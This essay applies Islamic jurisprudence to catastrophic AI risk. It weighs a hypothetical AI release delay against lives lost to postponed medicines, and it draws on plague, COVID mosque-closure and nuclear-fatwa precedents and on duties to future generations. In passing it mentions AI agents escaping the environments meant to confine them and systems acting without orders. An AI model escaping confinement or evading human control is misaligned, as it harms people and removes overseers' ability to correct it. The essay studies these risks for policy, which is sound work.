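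AbuTaleb and colleagues also set five conditions for using the method. Scholars must judge an AI system by the law's purposes and maxims, verify which legal category it belongs to, understand how it works and affects people in practice, consider where it is likely to lead, and rank the competing concerns. They acknowledge that each condition is classical but that the list of five is modern. Nobody may use the method to excuse what the law clearly prohibits.

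The ranking depends on four factors: scope, severity, certainty and the availability of alternatives. Problems that affect whole communities come before those that affect individuals, and threats to life come before matters of convenience. Alternatives matter because people need an AI system less urgently if something else can do the job.

An AI catastrophe would clearly rank near the top on scope and severity. Certainty is harder to apply, because the rule reads: "Definite harms take precedence over speculative benefits."

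### Speculative harms and definite benefits

As written, the rule covers an easy case, in which the harm is present and the benefit is only promised. A company whose system is already giving patients wrong diagnoses can't excuse itself by promising that the system will one day cure cancer. Catastrophic risk often involves a present benefit and a possible future harm, as when a system already diagnoses patients correctly but critics fear that a more capable version will escape human control.

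AbuTaleb and colleagues' rule puts definite harms before speculative benefits, but it doesn't follow that definite benefits come before speculative harms, which is roughly al-Qaradawi's rule about imagined harms. A definite harm takes priority over a speculative benefit both because it is certain and because it is a harm. When a definite benefit is weighed against a speculative harm, only the benefit is certain, but the harm still has priority as a harm, so the rule can't settle which should come first.

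Elsewhere in the paper, AbuTaleb and colleagues lean towards prevention. They allow the law to restrict AI applications that could lead to greater harms, "even if those harms are not immediate or certain". They apply this principle when they oppose fatwas written by AI, because they fear that people will gradually stop consulting living scholars and that religious understanding will drift towards whatever opinions dominate online. These harms are uncertain, whereas easier access to guidance is a benefit that people can have now.

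However, that ruling took away relatively little. AbuTaleb and colleagues considered the access a convenience, and scholars could still use AI for research. Giving up a medicine that has no substitute would be a far greater loss.

They conclude by calling for restraint where harm is "credible and far-reaching". The word "credible" suggests the most sensible answer, which is to ask for evidence of the harm before considering its size.

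### A delay that costs 100,000 lives

Suppose a government can delay a powerful AI system for one year. The delay would give engineers time to make a catastrophe less likely, but 100,000 people would die because medicines the system would have helped develop would arrive later. These figures are invented for illustration.

If a jurist also counts every life equally and multiplies the number of deaths by their probability, the delay breaks even when it prevents as many expected deaths as it causes.

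If the catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people alive, he divides 100,000 by 8.2 billion and finds that the delay breaks even if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by about 0.0012 percentage points, or roughly one in 82,000. If it would kill one million people, the delay breaks even if it reduces the chance by 10 percentage points, for example from 15 percent to 5 percent.

The first figure, a change of one in 82,000 in the chance of extinction, is so small that almost any worry about extinction seems to justify the delay. But nobody can measure a change that small, so anyone who wanted a delay could simply claim that change. The second figure is easier to support with evidence. For example, testers might discover a specific fault that would help people attack hospitals, and engineers might need a year to repair it.

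A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, about 820 million people, lies between these extremes. The delay would break even if it reduced the chance of such a catastrophe by about 0.012 percentage points. That is about a twenty-fifth of the 0.3 percent risk by 2030 that the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert estimated, and about an eighth of the superforecasters' 0.1 percent estimate.

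A jurist could therefore support the delay without thinking that disaster is likely, but he would have to believe that the delay would reduce the risk. Engineers might waste the year, or a less careful company might take the lead while the careful one waits. In the second case, the delay could lead to 100,000 deaths and also make the catastrophe more likely.

### Where the rules disagree

The two versions of the example have the same number of expected deaths, but the juristic rules treat them differently. The table shows which choice each rule supports if a jurist uses it alone.

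| Rule | Extinction, chance cut by 0.0012 points | One million deaths, chance cut by 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Counting expected deaths | Even | Even |
| Harm before benefit | Unclear, since people may die either way | Unclear, since people may die either way |
| Tier | Even, since both sides concern life | Even, since both sides concern life |
| Scope | Delay | Delay |
| Certainty | No delay | No delay, but by a smaller margin |
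| Passing harm for lasting benefit | Delay, if the year's deaths count as passing | Weaker support for delay |
| No assured benefit lost to an imagined harm | No delay, if the medicines are assured | Depends on the evidence of danger |

The maxim on preventing harm gives no clear answer because each side can cite it. An official might say that the patients die of their diseases, so the medicines are a benefit and the catastrophe is a harm. The patients could reply that disease is also a harm, and is already killing them. They have a good argument, since al-Ghazali's definition of benefit includes averting harm. The choice then falls under the second kind of balancing that AbuTaleb and colleagues describe, choosing the lesser of two harms.

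Al-Buti's tests conflict when the jurist can't decide by tier alone. If he considers scope next, he supports the delay in both versions, because 8.2 billion people and one million people are both more than 100,000. He would never consider certainty, so even an imagined disaster would justify a delay if it was large enough.

The jurist might avoid this by considering certainty first and ignoring every harm that is less likely than not, but that would be too strict. Suppose a one-year delay would reduce the chance of a million deaths from 40 percent to zero. The delay would save 400,000 expected lives and lose 100,000, but the jurist would reject it because the catastrophe was less likely than not.

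Neither order works if the jurist applies it mechanically. A more reasonable approach is to demand evidence first and then consider size and likelihood together. This would probably exclude the 0.0012-point version, at least until someone could explain where the figure came from. It could include the 10-point version if the testers had found a real fault. The jurist may therefore prefer the delay that prevents the smaller catastrophe, although someone who counted only expected deaths would see no difference.

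Al-Qaradawi's rules are hard to apply here. A one-year delay is temporary for the government, but the deaths during it are permanent, so his rule about accepting a passing harm suits an inconvenience better than a loss of life. His preference for strong future benefits over weak present ones doesn't help much either, because saving 100,000 lives is not a weak benefit.

The medicines may also not be assured. A patient whose medicine is already in the pharmacy has an assured benefit, but the benefit is at best probable if an unreleased AI system must first discover the drug and the drug must then pass its trials. If there were only an even chance that the system would save anyone, the expected number of lives lost to the delay would fall to 50,000, and both break-even figures would halve, to about 0.0006 and 5 percentage points.

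The four factors in the Yaqeen paper don't resolve the conflict. Scope favours the delay, since a catastrophe would harm more people, but the harm to the patients is more certain. Severity doesn't help much because both threats are to life, and the fourth factor depends on whether there are alternatives. AbuTaleb and colleagues don't weight the factors, so two careful scholars could follow the whole procedure and still disagree.

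### Losses that people can and can't replace

Al-Fawaz and Samma'i describe another rule that bears on the example, which is that an irreplaceable interest comes before a replaceable one. Suppose a pilgrim in a state of consecration has perfume on his body, which the rules of pilgrimage forbid, and has only enough water to remove it or to wash for prayer. He removes the perfume, because he can purify himself for prayer with clean earth. Similarly, a worshipper who sees someone about to die must stop praying and rescue that person, even if the time for the prayer runs out, because he can pray later.

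A jurist could use this rule to distinguish extinction from other disasters. Survivors of a lesser catastrophe could continue medical research, but extinction would end every other worldly benefit, including the medicines that the delay had postponed.

But the death of each of the 100,000 patients is also a loss without a substitute. The rule therefore favours preventing extinction because of what humanity as a whole would lose. The rule is much less useful when the feared catastrophe would kill one million people, because both groups of victims would lose the same thing.

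Delaying an AI system is also easier to reverse than releasing it. A government can end a delay next year, but a company can't recall a system that people have downloaded. This is a reason to prefer delay at first, when officials know little but can still learn more.

The possible catastrophe becomes a weaker reason for delay each time officials renew it. If each year of delay led to another 100,000 deaths, a ten-year delay would lead to a million. To prevent as many expected deaths, the delay would have to lower the probability of a catastrophe that would kill a million people from 100% to zero. For human extinction, a reduction of about 0.012 percentage points would be enough. A jurist who approved a one-year delay could therefore refuse to extend it unless officials had found new evidence of danger or were close to repairing a known fault.

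### Who bears the loss

In the extinction version, the patients who need the medicines are also among the people the catastrophe would kill. This gives them their own reason to want a safer system, although someone who dies during the year gains nothing from the delay. In the other version, the million victims might live in another country, and the patients would die to protect strangers.

The risk can also reach more people than the benefits do. A company's customers might get expensive new medicines from an AI system, while people who could never afford them share the danger. If the danger were general and the medicines reached only a few, a jurist could cite the maxim that people must bear a private harm to avert a general one.

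Al-Qaradawi's rulings on medicine suggest some limits on benefiting one person when doing so harms another. According to Shaham, he allowed a living donor to give a kidney but not an eye, because no one may remove a harm by inflicting an equal or greater one. He also forbade surrogate motherhood, because it would benefit the childless woman to the detriment of the woman who bears the child.

A patient who agrees to take a risky drug endangers mainly herself, but she can't consent on behalf of everyone whom an uncontrolled AI system might kill. Still, a jurist would go too far by likening every risk to other people to sacrificing them. Driving a patient to hospital slightly endangers pedestrians, but nobody thinks the driver is sacrificing one life to save another. The size of the risk and the evidence for it matter here too.

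The same consideration protects the patients from officials. If rich countries wanted a delay and most of the deaths would occur in poor countries with few other treatments, the rich countries would be making themselves safer by shifting the harm to others. Paying for existing treatments would reduce this injustice but not remove it, because the patients who most needed the new medicines might have diseases that no existing treatment cures.

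### Whether there is a safer route

Ibn Taymiyya allowed people to tolerate a harm only if they had no other way to avert a worse harm or gain a greater benefit. This condition applies to both sides of the example.

Researchers might find most of the medicines with a narrow AI system that designs drugs but can't carry out long tasks on its own. Suppose using it during the year would save 90,000 of the 100,000 lives. Delaying the more dangerous system would then result in only 10,000 deaths. The break-even reduction would fall to about 0.00012 percentage points for extinction, and to 1 point for the catastrophe that kills a million. Like the man who wanted the impure medicine, the company would have trouble defending the more dangerous system when a safer one was available.

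The delay might also be unnecessary. Suppose the government could let hospitals and research institutes use the system under supervision, and that this alone would achieve 8 of the 10 percentage points of risk reduction. A full delay would add only 2 points. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, those 2 points would save 20,000 lives in expectation, far fewer than the 100,000 lost because of the delay. A jurist should compare the delay with the next best safeguard, because comparing it with doing nothing makes it look five times as useful as it is.

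The case is much harder if neither side has an alternative. The later jurists who allowed impure medicine did so because some patients had no other treatment. A patient whose only hope is the dangerous system is in a similar position, except that the system might harm people who never use it.

### The case for the patients

The best argument against the delay is that the diseases are already killing people. Doctors know what causes many of these deaths and can often estimate how many a treatment would prevent. The case for delay depends on disputed predictions about what the AI system will do and what a year of further work will achieve. In the case of the pregnant woman, jurists gave priority to the more certain life, though the doctor could identify the one person who would die.

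The patients can add that the argument for delay applies every year. By that argument, extinction would be so bad that even a tiny reduction in its chance outweighs 100,000 deaths this year, and another 100,000 next year. A government that accepted this once would have to explain why it should ever stop delaying. The law also has a duty to protect the real people who are dying of treatable diseases.

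This is a strong objection to delays based on size alone. It is weaker when testers have found a particular danger and engineers know how to work on it, because the patients can then ask when the delay will end.

### The case for precaution

The best argument for delay begins with the patients' own interests. A successful delay postpones the medicines by a year, and everyone alive afterwards can still use them. Extinction would kill the patients and end medicine. If people must accept one of these losses, they should accept the delay, because they can partly recover from it.

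Advocates of precaution can argue that a year of repairs is justified even if the chance of catastrophe is well under one percent, and can point to evidence that AI agents have already left the environments meant to confine them. When the evidence for the two sides is roughly equal, they can also cite the maxim on preventing harm as a reason to choose caution, although the patients would answer that their side prevents harm too.

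The officials' argument for delaying release by a year depends on having a plan for that year. They could say which tests they will run, which faults they expect the engineers to fix, and what result would lead them to release the system. Without such a plan, they would be accepting 100,000 deaths for a reduction in risk that nobody had reason to expect.

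## Two earlier cases: epidemics and nuclear weapons

Muslim jurists have had to rule on epidemics since the first decades of Islam, and on nuclear weapons for the past few decades. In both cases many people might have died, and nobody could tell the jurists how likely that was. None of the rulings concerns AI, so a jurist who wants to apply them to it has to ask how similar the dangers are.

### The plague of 'Amwas

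In 638 or 639, plague struck the Muslim army at 'Amwas, the ancient Emmaus in Palestine. It killed about 25,000 soldiers, according to historical accounts summarized in *The Plague of 'Amwas 638 or 639CE* (Dols 1977), and spread to the rest of Syria, Iraq and Egypt.

The caliph 'Umar was on his way to Syria when his commanders met him at Sargh and told him about the outbreak. According to *Sahih al-Bukhari 5729*, a report in one of the most respected Sunni collections, he consulted three groups in turn. Some of the early emigrants from Mecca said he should not give up the purpose he had set out for, while others said he should not lead the Prophet's Companions into an epidemic. The Muslims of Medina split in the same way. The elders of Quraysh, the Prophet's tribe, all advised him to turn back, and he announced that he would start back in the morning.

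Abu 'Ubayda, who commanded the army in Syria, asked 'Umar whether he was running away from what God had ordained. 'Umar replied that he was running from what God had ordained to what God had ordained. He added that if Abu 'Ubayda took his camels into a valley with one green side and one dry side, he would graze them by God's decree whichever side he chose. On this view, a precaution is as much part of God's decree as the danger, so taking one doesn't show a lack of faith.

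Then 'Abd al-Rahman ibn 'Awf, who had been absent, said he had heard the Prophet forbid people to enter a land where they hear there is plague, or to flee a land where plague has broken out around them. 'Umar thanked God and went home.

In this version, 'Umar decides before he hears any text on the subject. In a variant on Hadith Unlocked, an online collection, people are still arguing when 'Abd al-Rahman arrives, and 'Umar orders the return only after hearing the saying. The story is therefore uncertain evidence that a ruler may act against mass harm on his own judgment, but better evidence that he may act when his advisers disagree.

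'Umar also knew more about the danger than a regulator of AI usually does. People in Syria were already dying of the disease. He was unsure only whether his own party would catch it, and he could avoid that risk by giving up a journey.

Modern writers often describe his decision as an early quarantine, but not all classical scholars saw it that way. Dols lists three principles that shaped their debates: that plague was a mercy and a martyrdom for believers, that Muslims should neither enter nor flee a plague-stricken land, and that plague was not contagious because disease came directly from God. All three were controversial, partly because people could see the disease spreading. Al-Khatib, in *Plague and Epidemic*, argues that theology dominated the classical discussions, while medical ethics dominated those about COVID-19.

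### Closing the mosques in 2020

In early 2020, religious authorities in many countries suspended congregational prayer to slow the spread of COVID-19. That March, the Federal Territory Mufti's Office in Malaysia compiled many of their decisions in *Bayan Linnas Series 225*.

| Date in 2020 | Body | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 18 February | Fatwa Committee of the Islamic Religious Council of Singapore | Mosques must turn away the sick, and must close if the outbreak becomes critical |
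| 12 March | Kuwait's Ministry of Awqaf and Islamic Affairs | No Friday prayer |
| 14 March | International Union for Muslim Scholars | Temporary suspension in countries with an outbreak |
| 15 March | Al-Azhar's Council of Senior Scholars, Egypt | States may suspend congregational prayer |
| 15 March | Malaysia's National Committee of Islamic Religious Councils | No mosque activities for ten days from 17 March |
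| 16 March | Morocco's High Council of Ulemas | Closure for daily and Friday prayers |
| 17 March | Saudi Arabia's Council of Senior Scholars | Suspension everywhere except the two holy mosques |
| 24 March | Fiqh Council of North America | Suspension is necessary, and flouting it is sinful |

The Singapore ruling (Muis, 2020) sets out its evidence most fully. The committee cited the Prophet's instruction not to put a sick person with a healthy one, and a report that he accepted a pledge of allegiance by messenger from a man with a contagious disease to avoid shaking his hand. It also cited a rainy Friday when the Companion Ibn 'Abbas had the caller to prayer tell people to pray at home, because he did not want them to walk through the mud. The committee added several maxims, including that harm must be removed, that hardship brings ease, and that a ruler's acts must serve his people's welfare.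 The Malaysian compilers named the protection of life as a common basis of the rulings, and cited Qur'an 2:195, which forbids people to throw themselves into destruction.

If rain and mud excuse people from Friday prayer, a deadly virus surely does too. But that precedent only allows people to stay home if they want to. To justify officials barring those who wanted to attend, jurists had to show that attending endangered others. Al-Azhar's scholars made this case by pointing out that people without symptoms could spread the virus, according to Egypt Independent's *Azhar scholars allow suspending Friday and congregation prayers*, so nobody could know that his own presence was harmless.

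The jurists acted before they were certain of the danger. The Singapore committee admitted that the virus had not been shown to affect a whole population, or to be certain to kill those it infected. It still called the disease an emergency because people feared its consequences and it was causing anxiety. Taken literally, this standard is far too low, since a rumour can also cause anxiety, but the committee had stronger evidence, because thousands of people had died abroad and the virus was spreading within Singapore. The Saudi council, according to Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia closes all mosques for prayers except the Two Holy Mosques* (2020), relied on medical reports about how fast and how widely the infection spread. Both bodies were therefore acting on a known disease that was already killing people, though they didn't know how many more it would kill.

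Their rulings also became stricter as the evidence grew. On 15 March, al-Azhar's scholars said only that suspension was permissible. By 3 April, according to Selangor Journal, they held that gathering during the outbreak, even for worship, was against Islamic law. In February, the Singapore committee had already stated what would lead it to close the mosques. The exact wording is in some doubt, because closure in a critical outbreak is "required" in the committee's own English text but "permissible" in the Malaysian compilation's quotation of it.

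### How jurists set life against worship

The jurists justified the closures without claiming that life outranks religion, which would have reversed al-Ghazali's order. The Fiqh Council of North America explained, in a statement prepared by Qadhi (2020), that it was suspending only communal prayer, which most scholars do not consider an individual obligation. Muslims still had to pray at home, where the ordinary noon prayer replaced the Friday prayer.

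Islamic law already provided a substitute for what people lost, so jurists could protect life without deciding whether it ranks above what was lost. The precedent is therefore most useful for AI restrictions that leave people a reasonable alternative.

Protection of life didn't always lead to mosque closures either. *The Islamic principle of ḥifẓ al-nafs (protection of life) and COVID-19* describes a mosque in the Indonesian city of Bengkulu that continued congregational prayer even though the governor had declared the city a red zone. Its managers also appealed to protection of life, and relied on masks, distancing and shorter prayers. Whether these measures were protective enough was a medical question.

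Most authorities recognized this and deferred to doctors. The North American council wrote that medical experts, not religious authorities, should assess when the suspension could end.

### The scholars who wanted mosques open

Yabiladi's *Morocco’s Salafists refute the potential closure of mosques because of coronavirus* reports the Kuwaiti sheikh Hakem al-Mutairi's argument that the Prophet never closed a mosque, although epidemics were common in his time. Al-Mutairi blamed the calls for closure on a secular, materialist culture from the West. The Moroccan preacher Omar Haddouchi said that people had taken refuge in mosques during earlier plagues.

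The argument from history does show that closing every mosque in a country because of disease was unusual. The only closure the Singapore committee cited was of the Grand Mosque in Mecca in 1979, after armed men seized it. Ayman Shabana nevertheless argues, in research described in Georgetown University in Qatar's *Georgetown Scholar Publishes Research on the Historical Roots of Islamic Responses*, that the COVID-19 measures belong to an established tradition. He is right about the principle of avoiding infection, even if the scale was new. Earlier Muslims crowded into mosques during plagues, but that doesn't show it was safe. The Hastings Center's *Religion During the Coronavirus Pandemic*, an essay by Mohammed Ghaly, reports the majority's reply that early scholars lacked the scientific information later jurists had.

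Some of the opponents Ghaly describes argued that the virus could infect nobody without God's permission, so a true Muslim should fear God and not an invisible virus. 'Umar had already answered this argument, because closing a mosque is as much subject to God's decree as infection is.

A Moroccan preacher, Abou Naim, objected on different grounds, saying that the epidemic had not reached a dangerous level. If he had been right, there would have been much less reason to give up Friday prayer. But hospitals could check his claim within weeks by counting patients. People who disagree about whether AI will escape human control may have no comparable figures until it is too late to use them.

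### Khamenei's ruling against nuclear weapons

The best-known Islamic ruling against nuclear weapons came from Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader of Iran, who died on 28 February 2026 in the first American and Israeli strikes of the present war. He was a Shia jurist, and Sunni Muslims do not consider his opinions binding.

Shapoo (2026), in *With Ali Khamenei gone, who will restrain Iran from pursuing nuclear weapons?*, gives the argument that best fits the ruling. Qur'an 2:190 permits Muslims to fight those who fight them, but forbids them to transgress. Jurists derived a duty to spare non-combatants from the Qur'an and the Prophet's practice. A nuclear weapon can't spare them, so using one is a transgression even in a just war. The objection is to the means of fighting, and doesn't depend on an estimate of how likely nuclear war is.

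Sources disagree about what Khamenei prohibited. He gave an oral ruling in October 2003. In August 2005, Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency that he had forbidden the production, stockpiling and use of nuclear weapons (Goldberg 2026, *Could Iran legalize nuclear bombs?*). But Shapoo notes that at other times Khamenei seemed to forbid only use and to allow development and stockpiling. Some critics say he never issued a formal written fatwa, and that Iranian diplomats later applied the term to the last paragraph of a message he sent to a disarmament conference in 2010. The National (2026), in *Did Ali Khamenei’s ‘nuclear fatwa’ die with him?*, also reports that no clear text was ever public, though his website summarized his position as a ban on both building and using the weapons. Isfahani's hostile account, *Iran’s ayatollah pushes the nuclear limits* (2026), describes the ruling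 as a narrow ban on use that Iran falsely presented as a ban on the bomb.

The ruling's legal status is just as uncertain. Naqvi argues in *The atomic fatwa* that Iran always presented it abroad as a fatwa, not a governmental decree (hukm). In Shia law, a decree stays in force until a successor repeals it. A fatwa no longer binds the community as a whole once the jurist who issued it dies, though his existing followers may keep to it. Vanguardia's *Irán debate su doctrina nuclear tras dos guerras con EU e Israel* instead describes the ruling as an order that Khamenei issued as head of state and that bound the armed forces.

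Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, leaned towards the first view in March. He said a fatwa "depends on the person who issues it" (TASS, *Iran’s nuclear weapons issue depends on new leader’s position*). At the time, the new leader, Khamenei's son Mojtaba, had not yet stated his position. By late November Iran had not formally reversed the ban.

### The case for a deterrent

Since the war began, more Iranian clerics have called for a bomb. Mohammad Javad Haj Ali Akbari, an interim Friday prayer leader in Tehran, asked for a revision of the nuclear doctrine on 30 October. ABC Color's *Crecen en Irán los llamados a desarrollar el arma nuclear* (2026) reports that in November the Assembly of Experts, the 88 clerics who choose the supreme leader, called it an unavoidable necessity to acquire "the necessary deterrence" and to study leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Later that month,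 General Mohammad Jafar Asadi said that rulings on the bomb might change with circumstances. According to the Egyptian newspaper Veto, he added that he was not qualified to issue a fatwa.

None of these statements is a fatwa permitting nuclear weapons, and their reasoning is mostly strategic. Iran held back from building a bomb, and its enemies attacked it twice anyway. A jurist could support this position with Qur'an 8:60, in which God commands believers to prepare whatever force they can to frighten their enemies. He could add that a weapon that prevents a war protects the lives of everyone who would have died in it. Naqvi describes another possible justification, the Iranian doctrine of expediency (maslahat), under which the supreme leader may suspend even primary rules of Islam if the state's survival is at risk.

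A nuclear weapon deters an enemy only if the enemy believes it might be used, so a jurist who permits possession but forbids use has to hope that the enemy doesn't believe him. If he also permits use, his position conflicts with the duty to spare non-combatants, and al-Ghazali's ruling about the captives doesn't cover the people of a bombed city. Possession may not prevent war either, since Iranian advocates of restraint expect that building a bomb would provoke severe retaliation.

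Iran's debate doesn't represent Islamic law as a whole. Pakistan, which is mostly Sunni, tested nuclear weapons in 1998, but a government's actions are not a legal ruling.

### Five points of comparison with AI

| | Epidemics | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability** | Doctors can soon measure it | Nobody can measure the chance of war, but the effects are known | Experts dispute the chance of catastrophe and some of the effects |
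| **Speed** | Days to weeks | Years to build, minutes to use | Months to build, possibly hours to cause harm |
| **Reversibility** | Officials can reopen a mosque | A state can dismantle a bomb but not undo its use | A company can withdraw its own service but not downloaded copies |
| **Intention** | Usually none | An attacker means to kill | Present in misuse, absent in loss of control |
| **Civilian benefit** | Worship, for which there is a substitute | Little from the bomb, much from related technology | Large, and often from the same system |

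In terms of probability, AI risk is closer to the risk of nuclear war than to that of an epidemic. Jurists ruling on epidemics could be more confident than those ruling on AI because they had patients to count. A jurist can condemn nuclear weapons without estimating the chance of war because he knows what they do to a city, but he knows much less about what an uncontrolled AI system would do.

The Singapore committee could wait for the outbreak to worsen because an epidemic grows over days and weeks. An AI agent might do most of its damage before anyone noticed, as the Hugging Face attack suggests, which is a reason not to copy the committee too closely. A regulator would have to decide in advance which test results would halt a release, instead of deliberating during an attack.

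The two cases also differ in the harm a mistaken precaution can do. If the jurists of 2020 had overestimated the virus, Muslims would have lost some weeks of communal prayer. A state that gives up nuclear weapons when it still needs them might lose a war, which is why the argument for deterrence is hard to dismiss. Briefly delaying an AI system is more like closing a mosque, unless patients are waiting for a medicine that depends on the system.

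People can cause harm with AI deliberately or by accident. Someone who uses an AI system to make a biological weapon resembles the state that drops a nuclear bomb, and according to ABC Color, Khamenei's ruling also covered biological weapons. A developer who loses control of a system resembles the worshipper who unintentionally infects his neighbours. The North American council called it sinful to flout the rules and put others at risk, so good intentions would not excuse a developer from similar rules.

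The nuclear comparison is weakest on civilian benefit. Iran could renounce nuclear weapons and still claim a right to nuclear power, because engineers can distinguish civilian from military use fairly well. For example, Iran has enriched uranium to 60 percent, and military use needs about 90 percent. Even so, inspectors don't know where more than 400 kilograms of the 60 percent material is. AI has no agreed equivalent of the enrichment level. The skill that helps an AI system design a vaccine may also help it design a virus, and the system's files are far easier to copy and hide than uranium.

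### What the two precedents support

The epidemic rulings are a good precedent for a temporary restriction on AI that responds to an observed danger. If testers found that a new system repeatedly escaped the computers meant to confine it, a regulator could suspend its release, let hospitals use an older system in the meantime, and lift the suspension once independent testers confirmed that the problem was fixed. The regulator would not have to prove that the system would kill anybody, just as the jurists did not have to prove that a particular worshipper was infected.

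The analogy fails if the danger has no early stage that people can observe, or if the experts disagree. In 2020, jurists could tell Muslims to follow the doctors, but AI experts are divided, so a jurist would have to specify which of them to follow. These rulings also do not justify an indefinite ban, since the jurists who closed the mosques expected to reopen them.

On its broadest reading, Khamenei's ruling instead supports a standing prohibition on a particular weapon, however unlikely anyone is to use it. By analogy, a jurist could forbid building an AI system to spread a disease or attack a whole population's water supply. Extending the ban to general-purpose AI would be harder, because most people who use such a system harm nobody. The jurist would first have to show that the system by its nature could not be limited to lawful uses, which is the disputed claim about loss of control.

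The dispute over the ruling's wording and status is also a warning to anyone who wants a fatwa to restrain AI. For two decades diplomats cited a prohibition whose text nobody could produce, and the prohibition came into doubt as soon as its author died. Libnanews' *Iran* points out that Iran's treaty obligations do not depend on the fatwa, and that a religious assurance cannot replace physical inspection.

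Governments may well use the deterrence argument to claim that they must build the most powerful AI systems because their rivals will. Qur'an 8:60 would support their case as much as it supports the case for an Iranian bomb. But unlike a bomb, which goes unused until someone launches it, a powerful enough AI system might act without orders if the fears about loss of control are justified. The country that built it to frighten its enemies would then be among the first in danger.

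## Extinction, future generations and the Last Hour

If AI systems killed 99 percent of the people alive today, about 82 million would survive and could have children. If the systems killed everyone, those 82 million would die too and nobody would ever be born again. A jurist who counts only deaths would consider the second disaster about one percent worse. If he thinks it is also worse for another reason, he has to say what the law values besides the lives of the people who die.

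### Counting people who might never live

The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99 percent of people, because humanity might otherwise last for a very long time. Most of the people who will ever live may not have been born yet.

Riedener, in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, shows how large this loss is if one adds up welfare as utilitarians do. Raising the chance of human survival by a millionth of a percentage point (one chance in 100 million) would be worth as much, in expectation, as saving about a billion people for certain. This implies about 100 quadrillion future lives.

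Such figures outweigh everything else in the calculation. The hypothetical one-year delay, which led to 100,000 deaths, would save as many lives as it lost, on average, if it cut the chance of extinction by one in 82,000. If a jurist also counted 100 quadrillion possible people, a cut of one in a trillion would be enough, and no test of an AI system could detect so small a change.

Other philosophers reply that someone who never comes into existence can't lose anything. On their view, extinction is bad only because of how people die. If everyone freely chose not to have children and the last person died peacefully of old age, nobody would have done anything wrong.

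Torres (2017) explains that Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk also includes events that would permanently prevent a "posthuman civilization" of people with greatly enhanced minds and bodies. A Muslim jurist can value humanity's survival without wanting such a civilization.

### Lineage and the survival of the species

In Islamic law, human continuity fits most obviously under the protection of lineage, one of the five goods. The jurist Musa Furber makes the fullest case for this in the Tabah Foundation's *Obligations to Future Generations*. Furber (2012) quotes Ibn Ashur, who held that lineage, if it means procreation, is plainly a necessity because the human species would dwindle if people stopped having children. On this view, protecting procreation is equivalent to protecting lives.

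Furber also argues that every purpose of the law presupposes human beings, since only people can preserve the Quran, teach Islam or follow the law. This argument is weaker, because a traffic code also presupposes drivers but doesn't oblige anyone to drive. Ibn Ashur's remark is better evidence, since he names the decline of the species as the harm. Furber admits, however, that Ibn Ashur did not list human existence as a separate purpose.

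Classical jurists nevertheless left individuals a lot of freedom over whether to have children. Al-Ghazali allowed a married couple to practise withdrawal to avoid pregnancy. He distinguished this from abortion and infanticide, which he called offences against a being that already exists. On his reasoning, a couple who remain childless don't wrong the child they might have had.

Al-Shatibi explained how an act can be optional for each person but obligatory for people as a whole. In one of his examples, a man may stay single without blame, but if everyone permanently gave up marriage, they would defeat the law's aim of preserving the human species.

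Duties to later people don't necessarily imply a duty to ensure that such people exist. A man who must leave his grandchildren clean water, for example, has no duty to have grandchildren. But al-Shatibi's argument provides a separate duty to keep humanity going, which falls on the community and isn't owed to possible people. A Hanafi might call this duty a right of God, the school's term for a claim that benefits everyone.

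Extinction is therefore worse than the deaths it involves, and would be wrong even if it came about because no one had children. But al-Shatibi wanted the species to continue and did not call for the largest possible number of people, so his argument gives a jurist no reason to multiply a risk by 100 quadrillion future lives.

In one tradition, the Prophet encourages Muslims to marry and have children because he will take pride in their numbers. This comes closer to valuing a larger population, but it doesn't make each additional child a duty. Furber mentions what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion: if only total welfare matters, an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller one that flourishes. A jurist who requires continuity and doesn't try to maximize a total avoids this problem.

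### Stewards who can be replaced

In Qur'an 2:30, God tells the angels that he will place a *khalifa* on earth. Modern writers usually translate the word as "steward", and *Al-Mīzān* (2024), a Muslim covenant on the environment, describes the role as "Responsibility on the Earth". Some early exegetes understood the word as "successor", because human generations follow one another. That reading links the role more directly to human continuity, but it describes succession without requiring that it continue forever.

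*Modern Technology, Preventive Ethics, and the Human Condition* uses stewardship to answer the philosopher Hans Jonas's question of why anyone has duties to future generations. It argues that God created the world and people hold it in trust. A trustee can't use up the property as if no one after him had an interest in it.

Furber thinks contemporary Muslim writers often move too quickly from such ideas to definite obligations. Abu Bakr Bagader and his colleagues argued that each generation may use the earth but does not own it outright, citing Qur'an 41:10, which says that God measured out the earth's sustenance. Furber objects that the verse reports what God did but contains no command. He finds Mawil Izzi Dien's argument more persuasive. Izzi Dien cites Qur'an 40:64, which says that God made the earth "for you", and takes "you" to mean people of every generation.

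Treating human stewardship as permanent is also difficult, because Qur'an 14:19 warns people that God could remove them and bring a new creation. He therefore doesn't depend on humanity to look after the earth. But this doesn't entitle people to cause their own extinction. Similarly, the guardian of an orphan's property may not burn down the orphan's house just because a judge could appoint another guardian.

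### The lands of Iraq

After Muslim armies conquered Iraq in the 630s, many soldiers expected a share of the land. 'Umar wrote to their commander, Sa'd ibn Abi Waqqas, telling him to divide the captured livestock and goods among the Muslims present but to leave the land and rivers to the people who worked them. In the version on Hadith Unlocked, he warned that if Sa'd divided the land too, those who came later would have nothing.

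'Umar knew he was departing from earlier practice. In another report, also on Hadith Unlocked, he said if it were not for later Muslims, he would divide every conquered village as the Prophet had divided Khaybar. The House of Islam's *Sahih al-Bukhari* has a third wording, in which he prefers to keep the land as a common treasury. Its English translation says he feared leaving "the other Muslims" in poverty, but the Arabic phrase means "the last of the people".

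'Umar therefore imposed a loss on living soldiers for the benefit of people who did not yet exist. This is good evidence against the view that only present interests count. But the loss was limited, since the soldiers still received the movable goods and revenue from the land could support living Muslims too. Jurists also disagreed about the precedent. Al-Shafi'i held that soldiers were entitled to conquered land unless they gave up their shares, and his followers explained that 'Umar must have obtained the soldiers' consent.

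The decision is also less relevant to extinction than it first seems, because 'Umar assumed that there would be later Muslims and asked what to leave them, not whether he had to make sure that they were born.

Endowments (*waqf*) have the same structure. The founder gives up property permanently, a trustee preserves it, and the income goes to beneficiaries. 'Umar endowed land at Khaybar on terms that nobody could sell it, give it away or inherit it. Many later founders named their descendants as beneficiaries, generation after generation, and then the poor in case the family died out. These endowments provided for descendants without requiring that any exist.

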